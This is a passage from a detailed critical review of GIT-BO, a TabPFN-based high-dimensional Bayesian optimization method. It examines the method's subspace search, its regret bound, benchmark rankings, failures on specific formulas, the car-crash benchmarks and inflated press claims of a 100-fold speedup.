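This favours problems whose best design lies near the middle, as it does in many benchmark formulas, including Ackley, Rastrigin and Griewank. Yu and colleagues argue that GIT-BO has no built-in preference for the middle unless the tested designs are centred there, but the 200 starting designs are centred there. They also shifted five formulas to move the best design elsewhere, and GIT-BO still beat BAxUS on all five. That comparison doesn't show how much the shift worsened GIT-BO's own results. On the Styblinski–Tang formula, where GIT-BO failed, the best design has every variable at 21 percent of its range. With 500 variables, each scaled to a range of 1, that is a distance of 6.5 from the middle. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to TabPFN's training data, but the distance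 may also have contributed.

Using the surrogate's slopes in place of the real ones creates another risk. If TabPFN wrongly treats the roof panel as unimportant, the new designs will all have roofs of nearly average thickness, so the new rows will contain little evidence to correct the mistake. The 200 starting designs offer some protection because they cover the full range of every variable. Keeping 10 directions also helps when only three or four matter, because the rest are then largely arbitrary and may include the roof.

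### Picking the next design

The computer runs TabPFN on the second batch and picks the design with the highest mean plus 2.33 standard deviations. It doesn't refine that design further, although it could use TabPFN's slopes to do so.

The program approximates this score by drawing 512 random values for each candidate from a bell curve with the predicted mean and standard deviation, and taking the largest. Yu and colleagues treat this as equivalent to β = 2.33, but the largest of 512 such draws is on average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean. The program may therefore favour uncertain designs more than the formula would. Because the draws are random, two candidates with the same prediction can also get different scores.

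After the test, the new row joins the table and the next round begins, with new predictions, new slopes and possibly new directions.

### What this saves and what it costs

GIT-BO never has to estimate length-scales or refit a model, but each round requires two sets of predictions from a large network, plus a backward pass to compute the gradients. The backward pass takes extra computing time, and the GPU has to hold the results of every layer in memory until the backward pass has used them. On the project's web page, Yu and colleagues describe the subspace as "found for free" from gradients that the model already computes in its forward pass, but a forward pass produces only predictions.

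Memory use grows with both the rows and the columns. With 500 variables, 700 tested designs and, say, 5,000 candidates, TabPFN v2 holds about 1.4 million separate lists for pairs of columns in each layer. The group ran its tests on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which are made for data centres, and names memory as one of the method's practical limits.

The time saved depends on the alternative. These are the average times in seconds for 500 rounds on the same hardware:

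| Starting designs | GIT-BO | Vanilla method | TuRBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,700 | 2,708 | 430 |
| 200 | 2,734 | 2,708 | 444 |
| 1,000 | 3,404 | 4,650 | 1,137 |

With 200 starting designs, GIT-BO took as long as the vanilla method, which refits its Gaussian process every round. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a TabPFN prediction takes longer than fitting a simple Gaussian process. GIT-BO was faster with 1,000 starting designs, because refitting becomes slow with that many. An engineer who can run only a few hundred simulator tests would not reach that number.

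### The regret bound

Yu and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee, with short justifications rather than a full proof. It concerns cumulative regret, which is the sum of the gaps between the best possible result and each round's result. If the best possible score is 12 and three rounds score 9, 11 and 10, the cumulative regret is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. This total never falls, but if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average gap shrinks toward zero and the search gets arbitrarily close to the best possible result.

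With high probability, according to the theorem, the cumulative regret after T rounds is at most

√(C₁ T β_T γ_T) + Σ (1 − α) √β_t σ_t + T C ε(T)

The first term accounts for the performance lost while learning the function. γ_T is the most information that T tests can provide within the subspace, β_T sets how much the search explores, and C₁ depends on the noise in the tests. The second term, summed over all rounds, is meant to cover what the subspace leaves out. α is the share of the information that the subspace keeps, and σ_t is the predicted standard deviation of the design chosen in round t. The third term accounts for the performance lost by using TabPFN in place of a Gaussian process, where ε(T) is the difference between their predictions and C is a constant.

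The theorem depends on three assumptions. One is that TabPFN's mean and variance approach those of a Gaussian process as the table grows. Another is that the function is regular enough for the Gaussian process's similarity formula, which would be hard to satisfy if a rail folded neatly at one thickness but buckled at a slightly different one.

The remaining assumption is that the directions in V_r capture most of the variation, with an error of at most half the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. In the three-thickness example, keeping one direction would give an error bound of about 0.76. This bound comes from work on approximating probability distributions, where H, called the Fisher information matrix, uses the slopes of a log-likelihood. A design search has no likelihood, so Yu and colleagues use the slopes of TabPFN's predicted mean instead.

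A good approximation on average doesn't guarantee that the best design lies near the subspace. The usual proof for the upper confidence bound relies on picking the highest score among all possible designs, but GIT-BO picks from a random sample along 10 directions. The second term doesn't fully account for this, because it shrinks as TabPFN becomes more certain about the designs GIT-BO has chosen, even if the best design is outside the subspace and GIT-BO can't select it.

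The program also explores less than the theorem requires. In the theorem, the standard deviation is multiplied by √β_t, which grows with the number of rounds. For a 95 percent guarantee, this multiplier would be about 3.5 in the first round and 6.1 in the 500th, even with the terms for the function's irregularity and TabPFN's error set to zero. The program keeps it at a nominal 2.33. This is probably sensible in practice, since values below 2.33 did better in the group's tests, but the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the algorithm they ran.

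If TabPFN's error shrinks fast enough, the bound grows in proportion to

√(r T (log T)^(r+2))

The bound depends on the number of directions but not on the number of design variables. Leaving aside the unknown constants, it comes to about 4 million for r = 10 and T = 500, or 8,000 per round. The average per round would fall below 1 only after about 10²¹ tests. With r = 1, it would already be 0.7 after 500. The bound describes how a very long search would behave, but gives no useful limit for one with a few hundred crash simulations.

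### Does TabPFN converge to a Gaussian process?

Yu and colleagues cite Müller and colleagues and Nagler for the assumption that TabPFN comes to match a Gaussian process. Müller and colleagues did find a close match, but for networks trained on Gaussian-process functions, and TabPFN v2 has a different prior. Nagler's results count against the assumption. He writes that there is no reason to expect a PFN to behave like a Bayesian prediction on tables larger than those it was trained on, and in his test of the first TabPFN, part of the error never disappeared.

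Elsewhere in their paper, Yu and colleagues cite this lasting bias as a reason for adding the subspace. The two positions conflict. If a function meets the theorem's conditions, a Gaussian process approaches its true values where there is enough data. A model with a lasting bias doesn't, so the difference between the two models can't shrink to zero. If that difference levels off at 0.1 points, for example, the third term allows an average gap proportional to 0.1, however long the search runs. The theorem would then guarantee only that the search gets within some fixed distance of the best result.

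The group tested the assumption on five problems with 100 or 118 variables. The average squared difference between the two models' predicted means fell sharply as the table grew from 10 to 5,000 rows. This supports the claim that the models become more alike, but the difference may still level off above zero. The test also compared only the means, while the assumption covers the variances too, and the upper confidence bound uses both.

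The subspace limits only where GIT-BO searches for new designs. GIT-BO keeps every row, so distant rows can still distort the predictions, and the subspace doesn't replace Nagler's remedy of removing them.

The bias may not matter much in a search of normal length. GIT-BO's tables grew only from 200 to 700 rows, which is within the range of TabPFN v2's training and below the point where the bias levelled off in Nagler's test. Some of GIT-BO's searches stopped improving before the end. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the bias Nagler described, but the fairly small size of the tables weakens that explanation. BAxUS, which uses a Gaussian process, also stalled.

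## The trial on 60 problems and what it found

Yu and colleagues compared GIT-BO with four Gaussian-process methods and picking designs at random on 60 problems with 100 to 500 variables. GIT-BO had the best average rank, 1.92. But it did badly on three of the 20 benchmarks underlying those problems. It is also unclear from the group's experiments how much of its success comes from TabPFN.

### The problems and the ranking

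| Type of benchmark | Benchmarks | Variables | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical formulas | 9 | 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 | 45 |
| Path planning for a robot (Rover) | 1 | 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 | 5 |
| Electric power networks | 6 | 118 to 158 | 6 |
| Car bodies | 3 | 124 to 222 | 3 |
| Simulated walking robot | 1 | 102 | 1 |

The formulas and Rover work with any number of variables, so the group ran each at five sizes. The formulas make up three quarters of the 60 problems, so they largely determine the overall average. A method that suits a formula at 300 variables will usually suit it at 400 too, which makes the trial closer to 20 separate tests than to 60.

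The power-network benchmarks ask for settings that keep losses or fuel costs low while the network obeys a list of constraints. GIT-BO works with a single result per design, so the group folded the constraints into that result:

penalized result = cost + ρ × (sum of all violations)

The researchers chose ρ separately for each problem, between 0.0002 and 0.04, so that the cost and the violations would carry similar weight. A design can therefore break some constraints and still get a good result if its cost is low enough. The trial shows which method makes the combined number smallest, but it doesn't show whether a grid operator could use the winning settings.

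Every method ran 20 searches on each problem. Each search started from a different set of 200 designs, and all methods used the same 20 sets, so no method could win through a lucky start. Each search then added 500 designs, one at a time, on a machine with one H100 GPU and 24 processor cores. The group estimated the computing time for all the benchmark runs at 72 million seconds, or about 2.3 years on a single machine.

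The competing methods were TuRBO, BAxUS, SAASBO and the vanilla method. The full version of SAASBO was too slow for the trial because it completed only about 310 steps in the 10,000 seconds allowed per search. The group instead used SAASBO-MAP, a faster version that keeps only the most probable set of length-scales rather than averaging over many.

To rank the methods on each problem, the group took the best result from each of a method's 20 searches and found the median. The method with the lowest median got rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. Ranks can be combined across problems whose results have different units and sizes, but they don't reflect margins, so beating a rival by 1 percent counts as much as beating it by a factor of ten.

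The group then tested whether chance could explain the differences in rank. The Friedman test compares all the methods at once and estimates how often differences in average rank this large would occur if every method were equally good. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two methods at a time, using the differences between them on each problem. Because testing many pairs makes a false positive more likely, the group applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance. These tests assume the problems are independent, so counting one formula at five sizes as five problems probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

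### Ranks and running times

GIT-BO took the lead in overall average rank within the first 50 steps and kept it until the end. BAxUS ranked first on the formulas, but fourth on the application problems, where GIT-BO ranked first.

Yu and colleagues report that GIT-BO found the optimal value on 29 of the 60 problems. "Optimal" here probably means the best value that any of the methods found, since nobody knows the true optimum for problems such as the car bodies. If so, GIT-BO ranked first on those 29 problems and had an average rank of about 2.8 on the other 31, where it often finished in the middle of the field.

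Among the formulas, GIT-BO did best on Rosenbrock with 200 variables, Dixon–Price with 400 and Rastrigin with 500. On Ackley it trailed the leaders at 100 variables but gained on the other methods as the number of variables grew, while TuRBO got worse. GIT-BO also did well on the power network and car body problems.

BAxUS ranked first on the formulas, but it had an advantage on four of the nine (Ackley, Griewank, Powell and Rastrigin). The best design for these four sets every variable to zero, and Yu and colleagues point out that BAxUS can always reach this design, however it groups the variables.

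TuRBO was the fastest method, needing about a sixth of GIT-BO's computing time for 500 steps. No other method beat either of them on both rank and time. BAxUS sometimes matched or slightly beat GIT-BO's final result, but took about an hour longer to do so. In an earlier version of the paper, the group wrote that the vanilla method was "orders of magnitude" slower than GIT-BO, but in their timings for 500 steps, both methods took about 2,700 seconds.

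The vanilla method's rank is also the least certain of the four, because of the dispute over which code produced it. The uncertainty matters, since the BO-Arena group regard this method as the state of the art.

SAASBO's rank raises a different problem. The first version of the paper, from May 2025, reported a trial on 63 problems, with 100 or 200 steps per search. GIT-BO's rivals then were SAASBO, TuRBO and two embedding methods, HeSBO and ALEBO. GIT-BO had an average rank of 1.97, ahead of SAASBO's 3.51. But GIT-BO came only second on the application problems, where it led on the power networks and SAASBO did best on Rover and the car bodies.

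In the later trial, GIT-BO ranked first on the application problems. By then the group had increased the number of steps, changed GIT-BO's settings and switched to the faster version of SAASBO, so it's hard to say what caused the improvement. The full version of SAASBO might still find better designs on some of these problems.

### Which part of the method earns the gain

To find out what makes GIT-BO work, the group removed or replaced one part at a time. In the most important test, they removed the subspace, which left ordinary Bayesian optimization with TabPFN as the surrogate. This version converged slowly and reached worse designs. With the subspace, regret was 8.6 times better.

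The acquisition function mattered much less than the subspace. Expected improvement and the upper confidence bound both failed without the subspace. With it, they gave similar results on engineering problems, and the upper confidence bound was slightly better on Ackley.

The group also did the reverse, keeping the subspace and replacing TabPFN with a Gaussian process. They tested whether the 95 percent rule would still find as many directions as there were relevant variables, using the three formulas on which it had done so with TabPFN: Branin (two relevant variables among 100), Ackley (three among 100) and Levy (three among 200).

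The results for the Gaussian process changed between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, the number of directions found with it kept changing and was often wrong, and the search stopped improving. Yu and colleagues concluded that TabPFN's slopes were more informative than those of a standard Gaussian process, but they had used an untuned one from a software tutorial. For the March 2026 version, they used the vanilla method's settings, and the Gaussian process found the right number of directions for Branin and Ackley and was off by one for Levy. Its regret also fell toward zero. They now describe the subspace as similarly effective with either surrogate.

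So the subspace search produces most of the gain, at least over TabPFN alone, and it works without TabPFN. These three formulas are easy cases for the method, since almost all of their variables have no effect. Testing the subspace search with a good Gaussian process on all 60 problems would show much more clearly what TabPFN adds.

Other tests varied GIT-BO's settings. The table below shows how eight ways of choosing the number of directions ranked on four problems, where 1 is best.

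| Directions kept | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Enough for 92.5% of the total | 1.75 |
| Enough for 95% | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3.25 |
| Enough for 97.5% | 3.5 |
| 10 (used in the trial) | 5.5 |
| 15 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 6.35 |
| 40 | 8.0 |

Fewer directions were better, and letting the number vary with the problem was better still.

The results for β, the weight on uncertainty, were similar. Of the five values tested, the lowest, 1.65, had the best average rank (2.0), and ranks got steadily worse up to the highest, 2.45 (4.75). The trial's setting came fourth, at 3.25. Since the lowest value did best, an even lower one might do better. If so, GIT-BO benefits little from exploring uncertain designs, perhaps because drawing candidates at random along 10 directions already provides enough variety.

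The group also tried three ways of drawing candidates within the subspace, and none was best on every problem. The alternatives to the default sometimes did as well or better on engineering problems but did poorly on the formulas.

These tests suggest that GIT-BO could do better than it did in the trial. So may the other methods, which also ran with fixed settings.

### Where the best designs lie

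Because GIT-BO searches around the average tested design, it has a head start on any problem whose best design lies near the middle of the search space. The formulas and their ranges are public, so anyone can scale every range to a length of 1 and calculate how far each best design is from the middle.

| Formula | Distance, 100 variables | Distance, 500 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley, Griewank, Rastrigin | 0 | 0 |
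| Michalewicz | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Dixon–Price | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Levy | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Powell | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Rosenbrock | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Styblinski–Tang | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| *A random design, for comparison* | *2.9* | *6.5* |

In eight of the nine formulas, the best design is at most about a third as far from the middle as a typical random design. Styblinski–Tang is the exception, and GIT-BO failed on it at every size.

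Rastrigin shows how much the location may matter. It's a sum of identical, symmetric terms, one per variable, so every variable affects the result equally. The matrix of slopes has equal eigenvalues, so any 10 directions out of 500 account for 2 percent of the total, and there is no small active subspace to find. The same is true of Ackley. GIT-BO still did best on Rastrigin with 500 variables. Its choice of directions can hardly be the reason, so the most likely explanation is that it kept testing designs near the middle.

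This makes the 45 formula problems weak evidence that the subspace works as intended. It doesn't explain GIT-BO's results on the application problems, unless their best designs also lie near the middle.

### Why GIT-BO failed on Styblinski–Tang

Yu and colleagues attribute TabPFN's failure on Styblinski–Tang to its training, since the formula may be too unlike the synthetic tables it learned from. *In-context Learning for Latent Space Bayesian Optimization*, a conference paper on searching for molecules and proteins, supports the general idea. In the searches it describes, another network first turns each molecule into a list of numbers. The relation between those numbers and the molecule's quality differs markedly from the relations in the tables used to train models such as TabPFN, and the paper's remedy is to add to the training.

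The formula itself is simple. Each variable x runs from −5 to 5 and contributes

½ (x⁴ − 16x² + 5x)

to a total that the search tries to make as low as possible. Plotted, this is a W with one valley at −2.9, worth −39.2, and a shallower one at 2.7, worth −25.0. The best design has every variable at −2.9.

The problem is hard because only the small term 5x distinguishes the two valleys. Among random designs, the general slope toward the better side accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in results, and it is spread over all the variables. With 500 variables and 200 tested designs, that slope would be hard for any surrogate to detect, so the difficulty need not come from anything unusual in TabPFN's training.

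Distance is another possible cause. Suppose TabPFN's slopes were perfect. The most important direction would then be the one that changes all the variables equally, and it would point straight from the middle to the best design. The other nine would be at right angles to it and wouldn't bring the search any closer. GIT-BO multiplies each direction by a number between −1 and 1, so a candidate can be at most 1 away from the average along the direction that matters. (The limit of √10, or about 3.2, applies only when the target lies evenly between all ten directions.)

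The average itself can follow, but slowly. If every new design went as far as possible toward the best one, then over 500 rounds the average would move by

1/201 + 1/202 + … + 1/700 ≈ 1.25

The search could therefore get at most about 2.25 from the middle along this direction, but with 500 variables the best design is 6.5 away. That means the search could shift each variable by 10 percent of its range, when it needs to shift each one by 29 percent. With 100 variables it could shift each one by 22 or 23 percent, which is much closer.

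Real slopes from TabPFN would be less accurate, so the best design might lie partly along several of the directions. In principle this would let the search go further, but its candidates would also be less well aimed.

The five shifted formulas on which GIT-BO beat BAxUS give some evidence on this point. They had 100 variables, and the random shifts typically put the best design about 2.9 from the middle, the same distance as for Styblinski–Tang at that size. So distance alone doesn't stop GIT-BO from beating BAxUS with 100 variables, but the distance is far greater with 400 or 500.

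So distance may explain much of the failure on the largest versions of Styblinski–Tang, but not all of it on the smallest. A simple test would be to move the best design to the middle without changing the formula's shape. GIT-BO should then succeed if distance was the problem, and still fail if the training was.

### Michalewicz and Rover

GIT-BO also failed at every size on the other formula, Michalewicz, even though the best design there is near the middle. Michalewicz adds up one term for each variable. The first variable's term has one valley, the second has two, and so on up to 500 for the 500th. The valleys are very narrow and steep, and the ground between them is almost flat.

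A few hundred tested designs aren't enough to locate 500 narrow valleys, so the slopes of a surrogate give almost no indication of which way to go. Searching near the middle doesn't help either. With 500 variables, a typical GIT-BO candidate differs from the average by about 8 percent of the range in each variable, which for the last variable spans about 40 valleys.

Yu and colleagues relate both this failure and the one on Rover to the "no free lunch" theorem, a 1997 result by Wolpert and Macready. Under the theorem, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible function, so a method that does better on some functions must do worse on others. This guarantees that GIT-BO fails somewhere, but it doesn't explain why it fails on these benchmarks.

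Yu's more specific explanation for Rover, given to MIT News, is that TabPFN's training data probably didn't represent path planning well. The variables in Rover are the two coordinates of each point in a set on a map, and the robot's path is a smooth curve through those points. The search looks for a path that reaches the goal and avoids obstacles.

GIT-BO's search around the average may also suit this problem poorly. In the standard version, the robot starts near one corner of the map and has to reach the opposite one, so a good path has its first points near the start and its last points near the goal. But the average of many random paths puts every point near the middle of the map, so GIT-BO begins with paths that bunch up there. With 500 variables, a straight path from corner to corner lies at a distance of roughly 5 or 6 from the middle of the search space, nearly as far as the best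 design for Styblinski–Tang.

Neighbouring points on a path also have to move together. Passing an obstacle on the left or on the right may be equally good, but the average of the two paths hits it. TuRBO and BAxUS avoid this by searching around the best path so far. On six other test problems, the group found that centring the search on the average worked better than on the best design, so the choice of centre seems to depend on the problem.

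### Other tests of TabPFN as a surrogate

Several studies from 2026 compare TabPFN with Gaussian processes as surrogates in ordinary Bayesian optimization. They are more relevant to GIT-BO's choice of surrogate than to its subspace.

*On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) ran 10 searches per problem with each surrogate, all using expected improvement. It favors Gaussian processes for problems with fewer than about 100 variables when evaluations take most of the time. TabPFN does not need refitting after every test, but many searches refine a candidate by repeatedly following the slope of the acquisition function, and each step requires another pass through a large network.

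GIT-BO avoids that extra computation by picking the best candidate from a random batch without refining it. According to the same paper, a Gaussian process can work this way too, which greatly reduces its overhead. Some of the difference in running time between GIT-BO and its rivals may therefore come from how each method picks candidates rather than from the surrogate.

*BOCoDe* (2026), a set of engineering benchmarks, isolates the surrogate more strictly by changing only the surrogate and keeping the acquisition function and the search for candidates fixed. It compared a Gaussian process, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), TabPFN and its rival TabICL under three search rules: the upper confidence bound, TuRBO and SCBO, which extends TuRBO to problems with constraints. Under all three, the Gaussian process was statistically tied for best, TabPFN ranked below both the Gaussian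 process and TabICL, and the random forest was worst.

*BOCoDe* still presents table models as promising, because one that nobody had tuned for searching was statistically indistinguishable from a well-tuned Gaussian process on several classes of problems. Its results also suggest that GIT-BO's designers could try replacing TabPFN with TabICL.

Table models look better in materials science, where a search often picks from a fixed pool of known candidates. *Out-of-the-Box Tabular Foundation Models for Bayesian Optimization in Materials Discovery* (2026) tested 55 combinations of 11 surrogates and five acquisition rules, plus random search. The surrogates included seven versions of a Gaussian process with different similarity formulas, so a bad choice of formula couldn't be the only reason a table model did better. The paper concludes that table models are strong surrogates.

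Hu and colleagues had reached the same general conclusion in an earlier study, but they found that TabPFN overtook a Gaussian process only after the search had tested roughly 10 to 20 percent of the pool. They also distrusted TabPFN's uncertainty estimates and sometimes combined its predicted mean with the variance from a Gaussian process. *Out-of-the-Box Tabular Foundation Models for Bayesian Optimization in Materials Discovery* instead used the full list of probabilities that TabPFN produces. GIT-BO reduces that list to a mean and a variance, so it loses some of what the network predicts, such as a result with two likely values.

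A condition like Hu's would be a serious obstacle in engineering design, where a few hundred tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible designs. But the threshold may not apply there, because pools of materials are very different from a design space with 300 adjustable thicknesses.

The group wants to apply its technique to problems with thousands or even millions of variables, and MIT News gives naval ship design as an example. TabPFN v2 is limited to 500 columns, so these problems would need a newer table model or a different surrogate. The linear models that Doumont and colleagues tested can handle about 6,000 variables, and their computing time grows only in proportion to the number of tested designs.

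## The car-safety problems and the claim of a 100-fold speedup

The July 2026 reports used a crash test as their example of what the AI can do. Three of the trial's 60 problems involve car bodies. One, called MOPTA08, comes from General Motors, and the other two are versions of a Mazda problem. The goal in all three is a light car that meets safety and other requirements, rather than the safest car, and none of them involves running a crash simulation.

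### A car from General Motors

Don Jones, a technical fellow at General Motors, introduced MOPTA08 at a conference in Guelph, Ontario, in August 2008, according to a list of his talks from the MDO Lab at the University of Michigan. Its 124 design variables describe the materials, the thickness of the metal and the shape of the vehicle. The aim is to find the design with the lowest mass that meets 68 performance requirements.

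According to the software company pSeven (2018), the real simulations could cover at most about 60 designs a day, and the engineers wanted an answer within a month. The benchmark comes with a car that meets all 68 requirements and has a mass of about 251 in the benchmark's units. The lowest known mass is about 222.7. Jones considered a method good if, after 1,860 tests, it reached a mass of 228 or less, about 80 percent of the possible reduction, while meeting every requirement. pSeven's own program reached 227.56. It used no surrogate, because in 2018 the company considered 124 variables too many for one.

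MOPTA08 replaces General Motors' simulator with response surfaces. To make one, engineers run the simulator on a sample of designs and fit a formula to the results. From then on they calculate the result of a crash instead of simulating it. A smaller side-impact problem from the 2024 preprint by Yu and colleagues shows what such a formula can look like. One of its requirements is

16.45 − 0.489x₃x₇ − 0.843x₅x₆ + 0.0432x₉x₁₀ − 0.0556x₉x₁₁ − 0.000786x₁₁² ≤ 15.7

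Here x₃, x₅, x₆ and x₇ describe the floor side, door beam, door beltline and roof rail. The other variables describe a material, the height of the barrier and the position of the impact. Checking a design takes only simple arithmetic. With x₁₀ and x₁₁ at 0 and the four car-part variables at 1, the left side of the formula comes to 15.1 and the car passes. With those four variables at 0.5, it comes to 16.1 and the car fails.

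The formulas in MOPTA08 are more elaborate. Jones's response surfaces use kriging, an older name for prediction with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian-process method searching MOPTA08 is therefore learning the output of other Gaussian processes. That should suit GIT-BO's four main rivals, so if anything it makes a win for GIT-BO more impressive. But fitted surfaces also tend to smooth out sudden changes, such as a rail starting to buckle, so a real simulator could be harder for every method in the trial.

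### Two or three cars from Mazda

Mazda, the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) and Tokyo University of Science jointly developed the Mazda problem. JAXA's *Benchmark Problem Based on Real-World Car Structure Design Optimization* (2018) describes the version with three cars, which has 222 variables, each the thickness of one structural part, and 54 constraints, some of them on collision safety. The aims are to keep the total weight low and to give as many parts as possible the same thickness in all three cars. Yu and colleagues also used a version with two cars and 148 variables.

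The original study used the LS-DYNA crash simulator on the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer. A single collision evaluation at Mazda took 10 hours. The public benchmark instead uses response surfaces for the collision constraints, and JAXA advises researchers to use at most 30,000 evaluations. At 10 hours each, 30,000 real simulations run one after another would take 34 years.

The three-car problem may be easier than one would expect for a problem with 222 variables. According to JAXA, the constraints on each car depend only on that car's parts, and the total weight is the sum of the three cars' weights. Without the aim of matching thicknesses across cars, the problem would largely split into three separate problems with 74 variables each.

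The thicknesses are also meant to come in fixed steps. Kohira, Kemmotsu and colleagues (2017), who proposed the problem, describe its variables as discrete. JAXA allows researchers to treat the thicknesses as continuous but asks them to state their choice clearly, since it affects the results. Yu and colleagues give no rule for rounding the thicknesses and list problems that mix continuous and discrete variables as future work, so they probably treated the thicknesses as continuous.

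### What the penalties removed

As with the power networks, the group folded the constraints, here the 68 requirements of MOPTA08, into a single result. They used a formula from Eriksson and Jankowiak, who had tested SAASBO on the same problem:

penalized mass = mass + 10 × (sum of all violations)

On the benchmark's scale, missing a requirement by 5 percent is a violation of 0.05, which adds 0.5 to the mass. Suppose one car has a mass of 228 and meets every requirement, while another has a mass of 226 but misses three requirements by 5 percent each. The second car's penalized mass is 226 + 1.5 = 227.5, so the search ranks it above the first, even though it wouldn't count at all under Jones's standard.

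Eriksson and Jankowiak kept the penalty small so that the mass would provide most of the signal while the penalty discouraged large violations. They noted that other methods can handle constraints directly. *Scalable Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) applied one such method, SCBO, to MOPTA08 with all 68 constraints in place, and described a problem of this size as out of reach for earlier methods.

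The penalty also hides which requirement a design has failed, so an engineer can't tell, for example, that only the roof needs strengthening. The surrogate also has to learn one complicated function instead of 69 simpler ones. But predicting all 69 results separately with TabPFN would take much longer. If the time grew in proportion, GIT-BO would need about six minutes per step instead of 5.5 seconds.

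For the Mazda cars, the group also had to combine several objectives into one, so they averaged them equally and added the violations, again multiplied by 10. They count four objectives for the two-car problem and five for the three-car problem, while JAXA lists only total weight and matching parts. The numbers would fit if the group also included each car's weight separately, but they don't list their objectives.

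Weighting the objectives equally doesn't necessarily make them equally important. JAXA's scoring formula rescales both to run from 0 to 1, using assumed ranges of 2 to 3 for total weight, in the benchmark's units, and 0 to 74 for the number of matching parts. The formula Yu and colleagues give doesn't include this rescaling. If they averaged the raw numbers, one more matching part would affect the score as much as the entire range of total weight. Treating thicknesses as continuous complicates this further, because two thicknesses would then almost never match exactly unless the program rounds them or allows a tolerance.

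Averaging also fixes the balance between the aims before the search begins. A carmaker might prefer a choice of designs, from a light set of cars with few matching parts to a heavier set with many, but GIT-BO returned one compromise per search. Yu and colleagues simplified the problems this way to focus on the number of variables. The comparison is still fair because all the methods were tested on the same simplified problems, but the results don't show that GIT-BO can find a car that meets its crash requirements.

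### Results on the car problems

Yu and colleagues report that GIT-BO consistently outperformed the competing methods on the car problems. They show the results in graphs and give no masses, so a reader can't easily check whether its MOPTA08 designs came near Jones's target of 228. They also ran fewer tests than Jones allowed, 700 per search instead of 1,860, and started from designs spread over the whole space instead of from the car that already met every requirement.

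The full version of SAASBO was too slow for the trial, but Eriksson and Jankowiak found that it beat the other methods in their comparison on MOPTA08 by a large margin. To save time, they drew fewer samples after the first 150 tests, and their results stayed strong. A similar shortcut might have made the full version fast enough for the trial.

### Where "10 to 100 times faster" comes from

The GIT-BO paper mentions a speedup of 10 to 100 times twice, both times in describing earlier work. Yu and colleagues write that table models had made Bayesian optimization that much faster, citing PFNs4BO, their own study of constraints, and a 2024 paper by Rakotoarison and colleagues on tuning machine-learning models. The constraints study measured speedups of 2.1 to 11.6 times, well below 100.

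They write that GIT-BO reached competitive or better results "within minutes", while BAxUS needed an additional hour to match it on some problems. They also write that BAxUS and the vanilla method needed "orders of magnitude" more time to match GIT-BO's final results. These statements are hard to reconcile. A full BAxUS search took 67 minutes on average, so if it finished an hour after GIT-BO, GIT-BO took about seven minutes and was roughly ten times faster. "Orders of magnitude" normally means at least 100 times.

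In March 2026, MIT News applied the range to GIT-BO, reporting that it consistently reached the best solution 10 to 100 times sooner than its rivals on the 60 benchmark problems. A few sentences later, the story notes that GIT-BO did not beat them on every problem. The story also counts five state-of-the-art rivals, but the paper has four, plus random search. Random search picks designs almost instantly, so GIT-BO can't choose them faster.

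Other outlets repeated the figure. Engineers Ireland reprinted the MIT story almost word for word. Digital Watch added that the approach had excelled in early tests in costly settings such as car crash testing, although the car problems in the trial used fitted formulas. If those reports do describe GIT-BO, then by July "10 to 100 times" had become about 100 times and "minutes" had become "seconds".

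The average running times for 500 steps don't support even the lower end of the claimed speedup range. SAASBO-MAP, the slowest rival, took only five times as long as GIT-BO, and TuRBO was faster than GIT-BO. The full version of SAASBO needed about 32 seconds per step, only six times as long as GIT-BO.

The claim could instead refer to the time needed to find a top solution, which is what MIT News writes about. A method that finds one early can be much faster by this measure than by total running time. Suppose a rival needs all 500 of its steps to reach its best result. To be 10 times faster, GIT-BO has to match that result in a tenth of the rival's time. The table shows how many 5.5-second steps GIT-BO can complete in that time.

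| Rival | Time for 500 steps | GIT-BO steps in a tenth of that time | GIT-BO steps in a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAASBO | 13,870 s | 253 | 25 |
| BAxUS | 4,008 s | 73 | 7 |
| Vanilla method | 2,708 s | 49 | 4 |
| TuRBO | 444 s | 8 | 0 |

A tenfold speedup over SAASBO or BAxUS is plausible on some problems, since GIT-BO often improved quickly. For a 100-fold speedup over BAxUS, GIT-BO would have to match the result of BAxUS's whole search with seven new designs. A 100-fold speedup over TuRBO is impossible on these average times, because GIT-BO needs more than a hundredth of TuRBO's time to choose its first design. The paper plots results against time for all 60 problems but doesn't calculate a speedup from those graphs.

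"Seconds" is accurate only for choosing the next design. The whole search of 500 steps took about 46 minutes on a data-centre GPU, with almost none of that time spent on evaluations. GIT-BO doesn't predict crashes, which a model such as Mistral's Crashtral does in seconds.

### Faster choices or fewer simulations

The earlier comparison with SAASBO showed that choosing designs faster saves little time when each simulation takes a day. Running fewer simulations would save far more. Suppose each simulation takes 10 hours, as at Mazda, and one method spends an hour in total choosing 500 designs. A method that chooses 100 times faster would spend 36 seconds, saving just under an hour. A method that chooses as slowly as the first but finds an equally good car in only 50 simulations would save 4,500 hours of simulation.

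| Method | Simulations | Choosing designs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow choices, 500 simulations | 5,000 hours | 1 hour | 5,001 hours |
| Fast choices, 500 simulations | 5,000 hours | 36 seconds | 5,000.01 hours |
| Slow choices, 50 simulations | 500 hours | 6 minutes | 500.1 hours |

The 100-fold speedup saves 59 minutes out of seven months, or about 0.02 percent. Needing fewer simulations saves about 4,500 hours.

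There is some evidence that GIT-BO needs fewer simulations. It had the best average rank from about the 50th step onward when every method had run the same number of tests. A method with such a lead will usually need fewer tests to reach a given result. But a rank doesn't show how many fewer, and Yu and colleagues don't report that number.

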